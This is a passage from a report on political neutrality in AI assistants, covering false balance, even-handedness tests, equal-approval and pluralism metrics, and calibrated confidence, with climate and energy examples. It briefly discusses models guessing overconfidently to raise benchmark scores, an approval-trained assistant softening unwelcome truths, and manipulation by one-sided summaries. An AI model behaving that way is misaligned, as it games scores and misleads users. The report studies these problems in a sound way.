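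An article can mention a minority view without creating false balance. The Boykoffs thought that, of the four kinds of story, those that presented both views but stressed the human contribution came closest to the science. Newspapers have since moved in that direction. In 2021 Lucy McAllister, Maxwell Boykoff and colleagues found that about 90% of a large sample of newspaper articles published in five countries between 2005 and 2019 represented the human role accurately.

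The psychologist Derek Koehler tested how false balance affects readers in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (2016). He told participants exactly how many experts on a panel took each side of various issues. Some participants also read a comment from one expert on each side. Those who read the comments thought the experts agreed less, and they were worse at distinguishing issues on which nearly all the experts agreed from issues that divided them. On the issues with strong agreement, they were also less likely to think the experts agreed enough to guide government policy. These participants had seen the full count, so an assistant can't assume that stating "97% of climate scientists agree" will undo the impression left by quoting one person from each side.

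The Boykoffs also classified how newspapers covered action on global warming. They took the scientific position to be that governments must act immediately and make the measures mandatory, so they counted a story that gave equal room to voluntary measures as a departure from the science. The journalist John Fleck objected in *boykoff revisited* (2008), on his blog Inkstain, that this mixed what scientists have found with what people ought to do about it.

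By then Maxwell Boykoff was making the same distinction. He criticised the moderator of a Republican presidential debate for asking the candidates, as a single question, whether climate change was a serious threat and caused by human activity. Scientists agree about the human cause, he wrote, but whether the threat is serious is "a judgment call". That judgement also depends on facts, such as how far the sea will rise, but his distinction is right for the two questions here. Giving the sides equal attention can be reasonable in an answer about taxing carbon, but it is false balance in an answer about the cause of warming.

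### Weight in proportion to the evidence

Wikipedia's editors guard against false balance with a rule they call due weight. An article should represent the significant views published in reliable sources, in proportion to each view's prominence in those sources rather than its popularity with the public. A view that only a tiny minority holds may get no mention in a general article, so the article on the Earth doesn't weigh the case for a flat Earth.

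Under the due weight rule, an article can state the human cause of warming as fact, however many members of the public reject it, because only acceptance among reliable sources counts. This makes the rule clearer than OpenAI's instruction to consider both acceptance and evidence.

Due weight is harder to apply to a carbon tax. Economists mostly agree that a tax cuts emissions more cheaply than rules such as fuel-economy standards, so an article can state this with some confidence. But no source can establish how much a cut in emissions is worth to a family with high heating bills, so on that question due weight can only reflect how often reliable sources give each answer. If academics and journalists lean one way on a value judgement, the article will lean the same way. Part of the argument also becomes about which sources are reliable, and Republicans and Democrats disagree about that too.

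### Equal quality of treatment

In November 2025 Anthropic published a test of whether models help both political sides equally well. The method, called paired prompts, gives a model two requests on the same topic from opposing political perspectives. A made-up example is "Write a persuasive essay for a carbon tax" and "Write a persuasive essay against a carbon tax". Anthropic used 1,350 pairs covering 150 topics and nine types of task, including essays, stories and jokes.

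Another model, the grader, read both answers in each pair and scored them on three measures:

- even-handedness, meaning that both answers are helpful and have similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence
- opposing perspectives, meaning that an answer acknowledges the other side's arguments or adds qualifications
- refusals, meaning that the model declines to help.

A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for the tax and a few bullet points against it would score poorly on even-handedness. Four models scored too close together to rank on this measure: Gemini 2.5 Pro (97%), Grok 4 (96%), Claude Opus 4.1 (95%) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (94%). GPT-5 scored 89% and Llama 4 scored 66%.

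Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views most often, but in only 46% of its answers. Leaving them out isn't necessarily a fault, since someone who requests a persuasive essay hasn't asked for a rebuttal. But a model can then score highly on even-handedness by writing two equally one-sided essays, and a user who asks for only one of them won't see the other.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers, including its own. As a check, Anthropic had two other models regrade a sample of the pairs. On even-handedness, Sonnet agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of pairs and with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94%. Human raters in a similar exercise had agreed with each other only 85% of the time. High agreement shows that the graders were consistent, but they could still all miss the same problems.

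As graders, GPT-5 and Claude disagreed most over Llama 4. Anthropic reviewed the answers by hand and found that GPT-5 had passed some pairs in which one answer only said that the issue was complex and didn't do what the user had asked. Claude had failed those pairs. Claude's grading seems better, because a user who asked for arguments against a carbon tax would get none from such an answer. But the disagreement shows that a model's score depends on how strictly the grader interprets the instructions.

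The Claude models ran with the system prompt from Anthropic's website, which includes instructions to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without a system prompt. That may have lowered GPT-5's score, though Gemini scored highest without one. The test mostly covered American politics, gave every topic the same weight, and covered only single answers to short requests, so it didn't measure whether a model stays even-handed through a long conversation.

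The most important limit of checking for equal treatment is that it doesn't check whether the answers are true, as the comparison of coal with wind power showed. If one user asks for an essay blaming humans for global warming and another asks for one blaming natural cycles, a model could make the two equally convincing only by inventing evidence for natural cycles or holding back evidence for the human cause. In an honest essay on natural cycles, the model could write that volcanoes and changes in the sun affect the climate, but would have to add that they don't explain the recent warming. That essay would be less convincing, and the grader could mark the model down for it.

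This may be another reason, besides ambiguous wording, why Amayuelas and colleagues found fewer even-handed pairs on climate change than on renewable energy. The score can't distinguish accuracy from bias, so someone has to check the facts separately.

Essays on a carbon tax are a fairer test. Supporters can cite evidence that the tax reduces emissions cheaply, and opponents can cite evidence that it takes a larger share of income from poorer households unless the government returns the money. But comparing the two essays won't show whether both contain false claims.

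### Equal approval

Stray and colleagues let people on each side of an issue judge the answers. Their neutral answer, which they call the point of maximum equal approval, has the smallest gap between the two sides' approval among the answers on what economists call the Pareto frontier. An answer is on this frontier if no other answer pleases one side more without pleasing the other less.

The table gives invented approval scores, from 0 to 1, for five answers to "Should carbon be taxed?"

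| Answer | Supporters of the tax | Opponents | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argues for the tax | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Favours the tax but admits its costs | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| Gives both cases in full | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| Says only that the issue is complex | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| Argues against the tax | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.36 |

The answer that says only that the issue is complex has no gap between the sides, but it is excluded because both sides prefer the answer that gives both cases in full. Of the four answers that remain, the one giving both cases has the smallest gap, so it is the neutral answer. Without this exclusion, a model could achieve balance with an answer that neither side likes.

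The argument for using approval starts from the idea that neutrality is meant to keep the trust of both sides. Stray and colleagues compare an assistant to a mediator, who has to do the same. They would rather have some assistants that everyone trusts than a separate one for each camp. In the study, readers who approved of an answer were also more likely to say they trusted the AI and would use it again.

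One objection to balance is that treating unequal sides alike preserves the stronger side's advantage. Stray and colleagues reply that seeking equal approval from each side gives a small group as much say as a large one, and that people often disagree about which side is stronger. In a debate over a carbon tax, supporters could cite the lobbying power of oil companies, and opponents the influence of universities and regulators.

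### The approval study

One of the study's 20 issues was a carbon tax. Participants first said whether they favoured or opposed taxing corporations on their emissions, and that answer determined their side. Grouping people by issue matters because most participants gave a mixture of liberal and conservative answers.

Each issue had ten questions, ranging from neutral to strongly charged. One of the carbon questions was whether a pollution tax wouldn't be the best option, since companies have more incentive to pollute than to go green. Five models each wrote a default response of about 150 words. GPT-5.4 also wrote one answer arguing for each side and a balanced answer, which had a short opening, a condensed version of each argument in paragraphs of equal length, and a closing paragraph on the trade-offs. Each participant rated four answers without knowing which model had written them. The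 table shows the average approval of GPT-5.4's answers over all 20 issues.

| GPT-5.4's answer | Approval on the conservative side | Approval on the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Argues the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Argues the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |

The balanced answer scored 0.08 higher than the default among conservatives and only 0.03 lower among liberals. With each side, it scored just 0.06 lower than an answer that argued that side's case. Of the eight answers tested on each issue, the balanced one came closest to maximum equal approval on 60% of the issues, and no other answer did so on more than 15%. On every issue, including the carbon tax, at least one answer scored above 0.60 with both sides.

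These scores are averages on a five-point scale where 0.75 means "agree", so 0.68 is mild approval. There may be a limit to how much approval a balanced answer can win. Psychologists have often found that people with strong views see even-handed coverage as biased against them (the hostile media effect). On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for one that argued their side. One participant wrote of school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin".

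The participants' comments also hint that balanced responses may give fewer facts. Among people who liked a balanced response, 13% mentioned its accuracy and 3% mentioned evidence, compared with 24% and 10% of those who liked a default one. People may have commented on whatever stood out, which in a balanced response was the balance. But two short paragraphs of argument also leave little room for facts.

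### Approval and truth

Stray and colleagues recognise the criticism that approval isn't the same as truth. Under their definition, a false answer about the cause of warming could win. Suppose that "Yes, mostly" scores 0.85 with people who accept the human cause and 0.30 with people who reject it, while "Scientists are still debating it" scores 0.50 and 0.55. Neither answer scores higher with both groups, so both are on the Pareto frontier. The vague answer then wins because the gap between its two scores is smaller, although it misrepresents the science.

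Stray and colleagues left such factual questions out of their study. They reply that most real controversies involve values, and that many apparent disputes about facts are about which sources to trust. They hope that equal approval would encourage accuracy because they expect each side to object to misleading arguments from the other. They cite research in which political motives helped ordinary people check facts.

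For example, supporters of a carbon tax would probably object if an answer claimed that it would cost every household $10,000 a year. But readers can only object to errors they notice, and they may also object to an unwelcome truth. The study recorded what people thought of the answers, not whether the claims in them were correct. The balanced answers drew on one-sided arguments that the model had been told to state as facts. Nobody has yet tested whether aiming for equal approval makes answers or readers' beliefs more accurate. It is also unclear how well the results would hold outside the United States, on issues with more than two sides, or in longer conversations.

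In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) thought it would be tiresome for an assistant to hedge every time it said the Earth is round, since the fact is so well supported. But if the user believed in a flat Earth, he would include the best arguments for it, because leaving them out would be disrespectful. He hoped the arguments for a round Earth would be more convincing.

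An assistant can sensibly address what a user believes without treating two positions as equals. If a user thinks the sun is causing global warming, the assistant can acknowledge that the sun affects the climate, then explain that it doesn't account for the warming since the 1950s because its output hasn't risen over that period. The user might still not approve of this answer, so an assistant trained only to win equal approval from both sides would have an incentive to soften it.

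### Covering every reasonable view

Two sides are often too few. Someone might support a carbon tax only if the government returns the money, or oppose it because she would rather have stricter regulation. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measured how many such views an answer represents. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society treats as acceptable in public debate. An answer's coverage is:

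coverage = number of reasonable views the answer represents ÷ number of reasonable views people hold

The researchers put 60 questions about politics and everyday values to 1,208 Americans. Each person answered three in their own words, voted on other people's answers, and rated how well responses from eight models represented their own perspective. The researchers used the votes to sort people into groups with similar views. A response covered a group's view if the group's members rated it at least 4 out of 5 on average. A model's score is its average coverage over all the questions.

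The eight models' coverage scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.42. Counting a view as covered whenever any of the models represented it would raise the score to only 0.69. On a climate policy question, people fell into four groups, and three models covered none of the four views. The other five covered one each. OpenAI's o4-mini covered the view of the roughly 80% who favoured regulation, while each of the other four covered the view of a group of about 5%. An answer could mention all four views and still score zero if every group felt poorly represented.

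Coverage differs from the other kinds of balance. In a comparison of seven models, those that covered more views tended to look further left to American readers (a correlation of −0.41 between coverage and a score on which higher values meant less slant to the left). With only seven models, this could easily be chance, but it is plausible because a bland, centrist answer can seem neutral while leaving out most of what people think. A later result is consistent with this. When an AI judge estimated newer models' coverage on political questions, Gemini 3 Pro came last at 0.19, although its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave both sides more often than any other model in the Washington Post's test. The judge is imperfect and had overestimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's coverage by 0.10.

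Stray and colleagues object that a coverage score can only rise as an answer adds views, even if the answer becomes too long to read or a new paragraph loses it another group's approval. A model could also pad its answer with positions that nobody holds. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore pairs coverage with a second measure, validity, the share of the views in an answer that people support or regard as defensible. If people hold four views on a carbon tax and an assistant lists three of them plus two invented ones, its coverage is 75% and its validity is 60%.

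*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) reports that models represented fewer views once a user had revealed a belief. If that holds for energy policy, a user who mentions supporting a carbon tax may hear less of the case against it, even though they probably know those arguments less well than the arguments for it.

### Who decides which views count

Poole-Dayan and colleagues take their definition of a reasonable answer from earlier work by Taylor Sorensen and others. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. Because popularity alone is enough, the claim that humans aren't warming the climate would qualify in the United States, and an assistant's response would have to satisfy the people who believe it to get full marks. The researchers avoided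 this by choosing questions that facts alone can't settle, which means someone has to sort the questions before scoring.

The survey respondents determined the list of views. About 60 people answered each question, so each 5% group on climate policy contained about three people. On some other questions, a single person counted as a viewpoint. Another version of the score weights each view by the number of people who hold it. This keeps a lone dissenter from counting as much as a majority, but it also lets a model score well by covering only the majority view.

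Stray and colleagues suggest a cutoff based on the size of each group. If an answer has room for four views, any like-minded group that makes up at least a quarter of the population should have its view represented. This is fair for questions of value because it treats people equally without requiring anyone to rank their ideas. The result depends on which population the assistant counts. A rejection of nuclear power that almost every Green voter in Germany would recognise might fall below the cutoff in another country.

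Counting people is a poor way to choose between factual claims. A quarter of the public can be wrong about the cause of warming, and the size of that group isn't evidence that it's right. Stray describes maximum equal approval as a quantitative version of Wikipedia's neutrality policy, but he would select positions mainly by how many people hold them or feel their consequences. Wikipedia's due-weight rule selects them by their prominence in reliable sources. The two methods could easily agree about which positions on a carbon tax to include, but they can disagree about human-caused warming, because many people reject a finding that reliable sources accept.

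A single answer may need both methods. Some people oppose a carbon tax because they don't believe that carbon dioxide is warming the planet. An assistant can report this reason, since leaving it out would misdescribe the opposition, and say plainly that the evidence is against it, so that the user isn't misled. It can then present the objections that don't depend on the mistake, such as the cost to poorer households or the risk that factories will move abroad, as fully as it presents the case for the tax. To separate the two kinds of objection, the assistant needs a way to decide which facts are settled.

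## Stating facts with calibrated confidence

Most factual claims in an energy debate fall somewhere between settled and open, and many are probable. An assistant that classified every claim as either settled or open would have to overstate the probable ones or leave them out. The calibrated-fact approach therefore needs a way to measure confidence and a way to express it in words.

### Measuring calibration

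To check a model's calibration, researchers collect many claims that it made with the same stated confidence, such as 80%, and see whether that share of them is true. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, turns the comparison into a single number:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A perfect score is 0, and the worst possible is 1.

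Suppose an assistant makes ten claims about power plants at 90% confidence, and seven are true. Its Brier score, for which lower is better, is the average squared difference between its confidence and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false). Each true claim adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each false one adds 0.9² = 0.81, so the average is 0.25. At 70% confidence, each true claim would have added 0.09 and each false one 0.49, for an average of 0.21. An assistant that said 50% every time would also have scored 0.25, so the overconfident assistant did no better than one that expressed no opinion.

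Exaggeration doesn't improve the score on average, and neither does hedging. If a claim has a probability p of being true and the assistant states q, the expected score is:

(q − p)² + p × (1 − p)

The second part doesn't depend on what the assistant says, and the first is smallest when q equals p.

Calibration alone doesn't make an assistant useful. In the example, giving all ten claims a probability of 70% is calibrated but doesn't show which three are false. Suppose a better-informed assistant gave 100% to five of the claims, all true, and 40% to the other five, of which two were true. It would also be calibrated, and its score would be 0.12.

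Ten claims are too few to judge a model's calibration. A model that is right 90% of the time would still get three or more out of ten wrong about 7% of the time. An overall figure can also hide a political lean. Suppose a model makes 200 claims with 80% confidence, half supporting wind power and half supporting nuclear. If 70 of the wind claims and 90 of the nuclear claims are true, the model is calibrated overall, but it overstates the case for wind and understates the case for nuclear. Researchers therefore need to check calibration separately for the claims that support each side.

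### Putting confidence into words

People seldom talk in percentages, so the IPCC has developed a vocabulary for describing uncertainty in its reports. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) describes two scales. Confidence has five levels, from very low to very high, and depends on the strength of the evidence and how far experts agree. Likelihood expresses a probability, where the authors can estimate one. "Likely" means at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "virtually certain" at least 99%, with matching terms for low probabilities.

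A finding can state both a likelihood and a level of confidence. In 2013 the IPCC estimated how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide in the air doubled. It called a figure between 1.5 and 4.5 °C likely, with high confidence, and a figure above 6 °C very unlikely, with medium confidence. The lower confidence means the IPCC had a weaker basis for the second judgement than for the first.

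Mastrandrea and colleagues also tell authors not to use "about as likely as not" when they mean they don't know. When evidence is overwhelming, authors may state a finding as fact without a qualifier.

The terms are not exact. In interviews, IPCC authors have disagreed about how to use the two scales, and some treat them as interchangeable. Dethier (2023) points out in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports* that the panel calculates likelihoods with two kinds of statistics that define probability differently. On Dethier's reading, a likelihood term expresses only how well the evidence fits a hypothesis according to some method. An assistant that translates "very likely" as "at least a 90% chance" is therefore simplifying, though the difference would matter little to most users.

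Ordinary readers misunderstand the terms more seriously. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked 223 people from a university community to read sentences from an IPCC report and estimate the probability the authors meant. Some saw only the words, some could also consult the IPCC's table of definitions, and others saw a numerical range beside each term.

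| Term | IPCC meaning | Median reading without numbers in the sentence | Median reading with numbers in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | under 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without numbers, the typical reader saw no difference between "unlikely" and "very unlikely". Participants also disagreed widely, and a quarter of them thought "very likely" meant less than 70%. Adding numbers to the sentence cut the share of estimates outside the IPCC's range from 53% to 41%.

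*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes the same pattern in a larger study with almost 11,000 valid responses in 17 languages. In every sample, people read the IPCC's terms as closer to 50% than intended. Budescu recommends always giving the numbers and redefining the words to fit everyday usage. Mother Jones' *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014) reports that members of the public gave "very likely" an average probability of 62%. In 2007 the IPCC used that term for the finding that human emissions had caused most of the recent warming. Many readers therefore probably mistook a strong conclusion for a weak one.

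Political outlook may affect these readings. In the university sample, attitudes to climate change didn't consistently predict them. But in a later, nationally representative survey of Americans, Budescu's team found that readings varied with ideology and views on climate change. Putting numbers beside the words helped people whatever their politics.

Two phrases for the same probability can also give different impressions of the science. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments. In one, 481 British residents judged a scientist's forecast of rising temperatures. When the scientist called the rise "unlikely", 48% thought the scientist disagreed with colleagues, compared with 22% when the scientist said there was "a small possibility" of it. People took both phrases to mean a chance of roughly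 20%. In another experiment, a numerical range suggested more agreement among scientists than "unlikely" did, and political conservatism didn't explain the difference.

A speaker's politics can influence their choice of phrase. Kause, Townsend and Gaissmaier (2019), in *Framing Climate Uncertainty*, showed 512 Americans a projection for winter rain and snow in London. It gave an 80% chance of an increase between 3% and 33%, with 15% the most likely figure. Participants then chose how to describe it to a friend. Those who thought the consequences of climate change more severe tended to say that the increase could be "as much as" 33%, while others tended to call anything above 33% "very unlikely". The choice also correlated with party and environmental values. In a second experiment, people who heard the "as much as" version thought the change more severe. An assistant can avoid both slants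 by giving the most likely figure and both ends of the range.

Admitting uncertainty can lower trust. PreventionWeb describes an experiment in which scientists gave their best estimate of sea level rise. When they added that storm surges could make the effects worse in unpredictable ways, the share of people with high trust in them was 4.9 percentage points lower, regardless of party. An assistant still shouldn't hide real uncertainty to keep a user's trust. But it can explain what is uncertain and why, which tends to help people understand, instead of just calling the outcome unpredictable.

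### The approach as a procedure

For a mixed question, the calibrated-fact approach has four steps:

1. Separate the factual claims from each other and from the value choices.
2. Give each claim a confidence and a reason.
3. Name any assumptions that carry values, such as the discount rate behind a cost estimate.
4. Answer conditionally: "If you weigh X most, the evidence favours Y."

The reason given in the second step lets a user check the stated confidence instead of taking it on trust. The IPCC similarly asks for a "traceable account" of the evidence and agreement behind each main finding in its reports. An assistant can often give its reason in one clause.

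A conditional answer can mislead if the condition is improbable. "If we finish the reactor within ten years, it will replace gas" may be well supported, but a listener can easily forget the "if". Mastrandrea and colleagues advise judging the condition and the consequence separately. If there is a 40% chance of finishing on time and a 90% chance that a reactor finished on time would replace gas, the chance of both is 36%.

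The conditions should also cover priorities that people really hold. If the evidence favours the same option under all of them, the assistant should say so. A country choosing between a new coal plant and a new gas plant might care most about air pollution, carbon emissions or reliance on imported fuel. The first two priorities favour gas, and the third favours coal if the country mines its own coal but imports its gas. If the country produces its own gas but imports its coal, all three favour gas, and it would be misleading to invent a condition to make the answer look balanced.

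### Three energy claims

It is well established that nuclear power emits far less greenhouse gas than coal. Coal's median lifetime emissions are nearly 70 times those of nuclear. Even the highest estimate for nuclear in the IPCC's 2014 review, 110 grams per kilowatt-hour, was far below the lowest for coal, 740. An assistant should state the claim without "likely" or "many experts believe", because the evidence doesn't support the doubt those words suggest. The claim doesn't settle whether to build reactors, since a user who cares most about radioactive waste can accept it and still oppose them.

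Experts dispute whether the cheapest carbon-free grid would run on wind, water and sunlight alone. In 2015 Mark Jacobson and colleagues published a study in which those sources met all the energy needs of the United States at low cost. Two years later, Christopher Clack and 20 co-authors replied in the same journal that the study contained modelling errors and relied on implausible assumptions. Jacobson's team denied both charges. In a 2018 study, Nestor Sepulveda and colleagues found that adding sources that can run at any time, such as nuclear, lowered the cost of a carbon-free grid by 10% to 62%. A 2022 review led by Christian Breyer concluded that most studies of fully renewable systems find them feasible at low cost.

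A precise probability would be misleading here. When IPCC authors can't justify a confidence level, they may describe the evidence and how far experts agree separately, and an assistant can do the same: "There are many modelling studies, but experts disagree, mainly about the cost of covering long periods with little wind or sun." It could then add, "If you want to avoid nuclear power even at some extra cost, a fully renewable grid is a reasonable aim. If you want the lowest cost, the evidence favours keeping other low-carbon sources available." The second recommendation is cautious, because keeping a source available doesn't require using it.

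**"A reactor that we start building next year will supply power within ten years."** The best starting point for a forecast like this is usually what happened in similar cases. Four reactors recently completed in the United States, Finland and France took 10 to 17 years from first concrete to first power. South Korean builders finished four in the United Arab Emirates, a country new to nuclear power, in under nine years each. For a country that hasn't built a reactor for decades, an assistant might say, "I'd put the chance at about 40%. It would be higher with a builder that has just finished several reactors of the same design."

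The 40% is only an illustration, and eight reactors are a small sample. But a stated probability is easier to correct than "it could be done in ten years", which would be true at 5% and at 95%. Once the outcomes of enough such forecasts are known, anyone can calculate the assistant's Brier score. How the 40% should affect the decision depends on the user's values. A user who most wants to cut emissions within ten years has a reason to prefer wind and solar, while one who most wants steady power in 2060 may think nuclear is worth the risk of delay.

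### When to treat a fact as settled

Teachers face the same problem when they decide whether to present a claim as true or as one side of a debate. The philosopher Michael Hand calls the first approach "directive" teaching, because it aims to persuade pupils, and the second "non-directive". Under Hand's epistemic criterion, as Warnick and Smith summarise it, teachers should treat a question as open only if people can hold opposing views on it "without the views being contrary to reason".

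Hand rejects the rival view that a question is open whenever people disagree, because it would make too many questions open, as David Aldridge explains in *Reading Task*, a study guide to Hand's argument. Some people deny that the Earth is round, but a geography teacher needn't present its shape as an open question. Another rival view, for moral questions, is that schools should teach only what follows from the state's basic commitment to rights and liberties. Hand replies that schools can encourage healthy eating even though the state shouldn't force anyone to eat well.

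Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy propose a "politically authentic" criterion, under which a question is open if it is a live political issue, for instance one that appears on ballots or in party programmes. The table applies four of these tests to a fact and a policy.

| A question is open if | Are humans causing most of the warming? | Should carbon be taxed? |
|---|---|---|
| People disagree about it | Open | Open |
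| It is a live political issue | Open in the United States | Open |
| Reasonable people can hold opposing views | Settled | Open |
| The relevant experts are divided | Settled | Experts can settle only the factual parts |

The political test, which Hess and McAvoy intend for the political sphere, works well for policies but badly for facts, because a party could reopen any scientific question just by campaigning on it.

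Hand's criterion has critics too. Tillson (2017), in *When to teach for belief*, rejects two arguments for it. The first is that teachers who don't endorse a view backed by compelling evidence teach pupils that evidence doesn't decide what to believe. But pupils may just think the teacher wants them to work out the answer, as Warnick and Smith point out. The second is that when the evidence for a claim isn't decisive, teachers can persuade pupils of it only by non-rational means, which is indoctrination. But good reasons can persuade someone rationally even if they aren't decisive.

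Tillson still defends the criterion for claims where being wrong has serious consequences, such as the link between smoking and cancer. A doctor who knew of the link but never mentioned it to a heavy smoker would be at fault. Tillson thinks expert consensus should decide what counts as known in such cases, partly because teachers mostly pass on knowledge that others have established. That reason applies even more to assistants, which haven't measured glaciers or inspected reactors themselves. But consensus can lag behind the truth, as it did when Darwin was right about evolution and biologists were still divided.

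Hand defended the criterion again in *Revisited* (2025), but it sorts claims into only two groups, and many energy claims fall between them. Warnick and Smith suggest a "soft-directive" style, in which teachers say which view they find most reasonable, give their reasons and invite pupils to look for mistakes. An assistant with calibrated confidence can also say how likely it thinks each view is. It can give a minority view a 10% chance instead of ignoring it, and raise that figure if new evidence supports the view.

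Someone still has to decide which views are reasonable and who the relevant experts are. A person who denies human-caused warming will think the denial is reasonable. The best response is to look at how the experts reached agreement. Their agreement counts for more if it rests on independent kinds of evidence and if researchers have tested the main rival explanation. If a brighter sun were causing the warming, for example, the upper atmosphere should have warmed along with the lower. But the upper atmosphere has cooled while the surface has warmed, as scientists expect from greenhouse gases.

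### Experts' politics, revisions and governments

Relying on experts could bring their politics into the answer. American academics are mostly left of centre, and the IPCC's summaries need the approval of its member governments. In *Playing semantics risks undermining climate action* (2025), Diana Ürge-Vorsatz, a vice-chair of the panel, worried about a retreat from scientific terminology in preparations for its next report. Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn that groups of experts tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and suggest that members write down their own estimates before any discussion.

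These are reasons to check how experts reached a conclusion, but an expert's politics don't change a temperature record. Politics has more influence on which questions experts study and how they phrase results, and the most influence on which policies they recommend. An assistant can therefore rely on climate scientists for the cause of warming without deferring to them on carbon taxes. When a report's summary is vague, the assistant can read the chapters it summarizes. It should lower its confidence where there is little evidence and nearly all the experts share the same politics.

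Official bodies also revise their assessments. The IPCC called the human cause of most recent warming "likely" in 2001, "very likely" in 2007 and "extremely likely" in 2013. In 2021 it called human influence on the climate "unequivocal". Its estimated range for the warming from doubled carbon dioxide widened from 2–4.5 °C in 2007 to 1.5–4.5 °C in 2013, then narrowed to 2.5–4 °C in 2021.

Such changes need not embarrass the panel, because it had stated probabilities and ranges, which should change when the evidence does. Saying "likely" in 2001 was reasonable for that year, and there was no reason to wait for certainty before saying anything. An assistant should give the date of an estimate that experts are still revising, and look for a newer one if it can search the web.

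Governments sometimes dispute a scientific finding. In July 2025 the US Department of Energy published a report by five authors whom the energy secretary chose. They concluded that warming from carbon dioxide appears to do less economic damage than people commonly believe. In September the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government, concluded that the evidence of harm to health and welfare from human greenhouse gas emissions is "beyond scientific dispute".

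The two conclusions are partly about different things. It is settled that the emissions do harm, but how much economic damage they will do is much less certain. An assistant can say both, and can state as fact that the department holds its position. It should judge the department's arguments as it would anyone else's, because the government's authority to change the law doesn't make its claims about the atmosphere more likely to be true.

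Schools face a stricter version of this objection. Some political philosophers hold that public institutions may promote only what all politically reasonable citizens can accept. Tillson's *On Deciding The Aims and Content of Public Schooling* (2023) argues that this view either has absurd consequences or undermines itself in trying to avoid them. The objection has less force against a private company's assistant, which nobody has to use.

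### How well models express confidence

The approach works only if a model's confidence in its claims roughly matches how often they are correct. A base model can be well calibrated in this sense because it is trained to assign probabilities to possible next words. OpenAI reported in 2023 that the base version of GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice exam, and that later training made it less so. GPT-4 is now old, but the result shows that training a model to be a better assistant can make it less calibrated.

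Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech offered an explanation for overconfident mistakes in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it, so developers who train for high scores end up with models that guess.

They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and deducting t ÷ (1 − t) points for each mistake. With a threshold of 75%, each mistake deducts three points. A model with exactly 75% confidence then gains nothing on average by answering, because 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0. Below that level, it scores better on average by saying "I don't know".

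OpenAI illustrated the problem with two of its small models from 2025 on a test of short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined to answer 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. So when they didn't know the answer, o4-mini guessed about 99% of the time and the newer model about a third of the time. O4-mini did slightly better on the usual measure, the share of correct answers, but a user asking it how many people a reactor accident killed would have been much more likely to get a wrong answer.

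On climate, models seem better at recognising falsehoods than at judging how strong the evidence is. *Automated fact-checking of climate claims with large language models* (2025), by Markus Leippold and colleagues, describes a system in which several models debate a claim, using sources such as IPCC reports, before another model gives a verdict. The system was highly accurate on claims that human fact-checkers had already assessed. The debate still reached the scientific consensus when the researchers added a model that argued for climate denial.

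Those claims mostly had clear answers. Romain Lacombe, Kerrie Wu and Eddie Dilworth set a harder test in *ClimateX* (2023). They collected about 8,000 statements from IPCC reports and asked models how much confidence the panel's experts had assigned to each. The best result was 47% correct, and the models consistently overstated the experts' confidence in statements rated low or medium. Newer models may well do better, partly because the reports and their confidence labels may be in their training data. Repeating a published label helps someone asking about sea level, but it doesn't show that a model could judge a new claim about batteries or reactor costs.

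Even a well-calibrated model can leave users overconfident if its wording doesn't convey its uncertainty. Mark Steyvers and colleagues, in *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), showed people models' answers with explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People overestimated the models' accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's internal confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

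## Informing, persuading and adapting to the user

An assistant can state every fact with the right confidence and still change a user's opinion. Whether it has taken a side depends on how it chose the facts and whether it would have given another user the same ones.

### Informing, persuading and manipulating

Someone who informs people gives them what they need to decide, whatever conclusion they reach, while someone who persuades wants them to reach a particular one. A manipulator also wants a particular conclusion, but bypasses people's judgement, for instance by lying or by presenting a one-sided case as a full account. This report uses "persuade" in a narrower sense than *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, which defines persuasion as "altering someone's belief, position or opinion on a specific matter". That definition would include a weather forecast, since it alters beliefs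 about rain.

Suppose a woman asks an AI assistant whether her state should subsidise offshore wind. The assistant would inform her by saying that offshore wind is expensive but has low emissions and steadier output than onshore wind. It would be trying to persuade her if it argued openly for the subsidy. It would be manipulating her if it claimed to sum up the evidence but left out the cost, even if every fact it gave was true.

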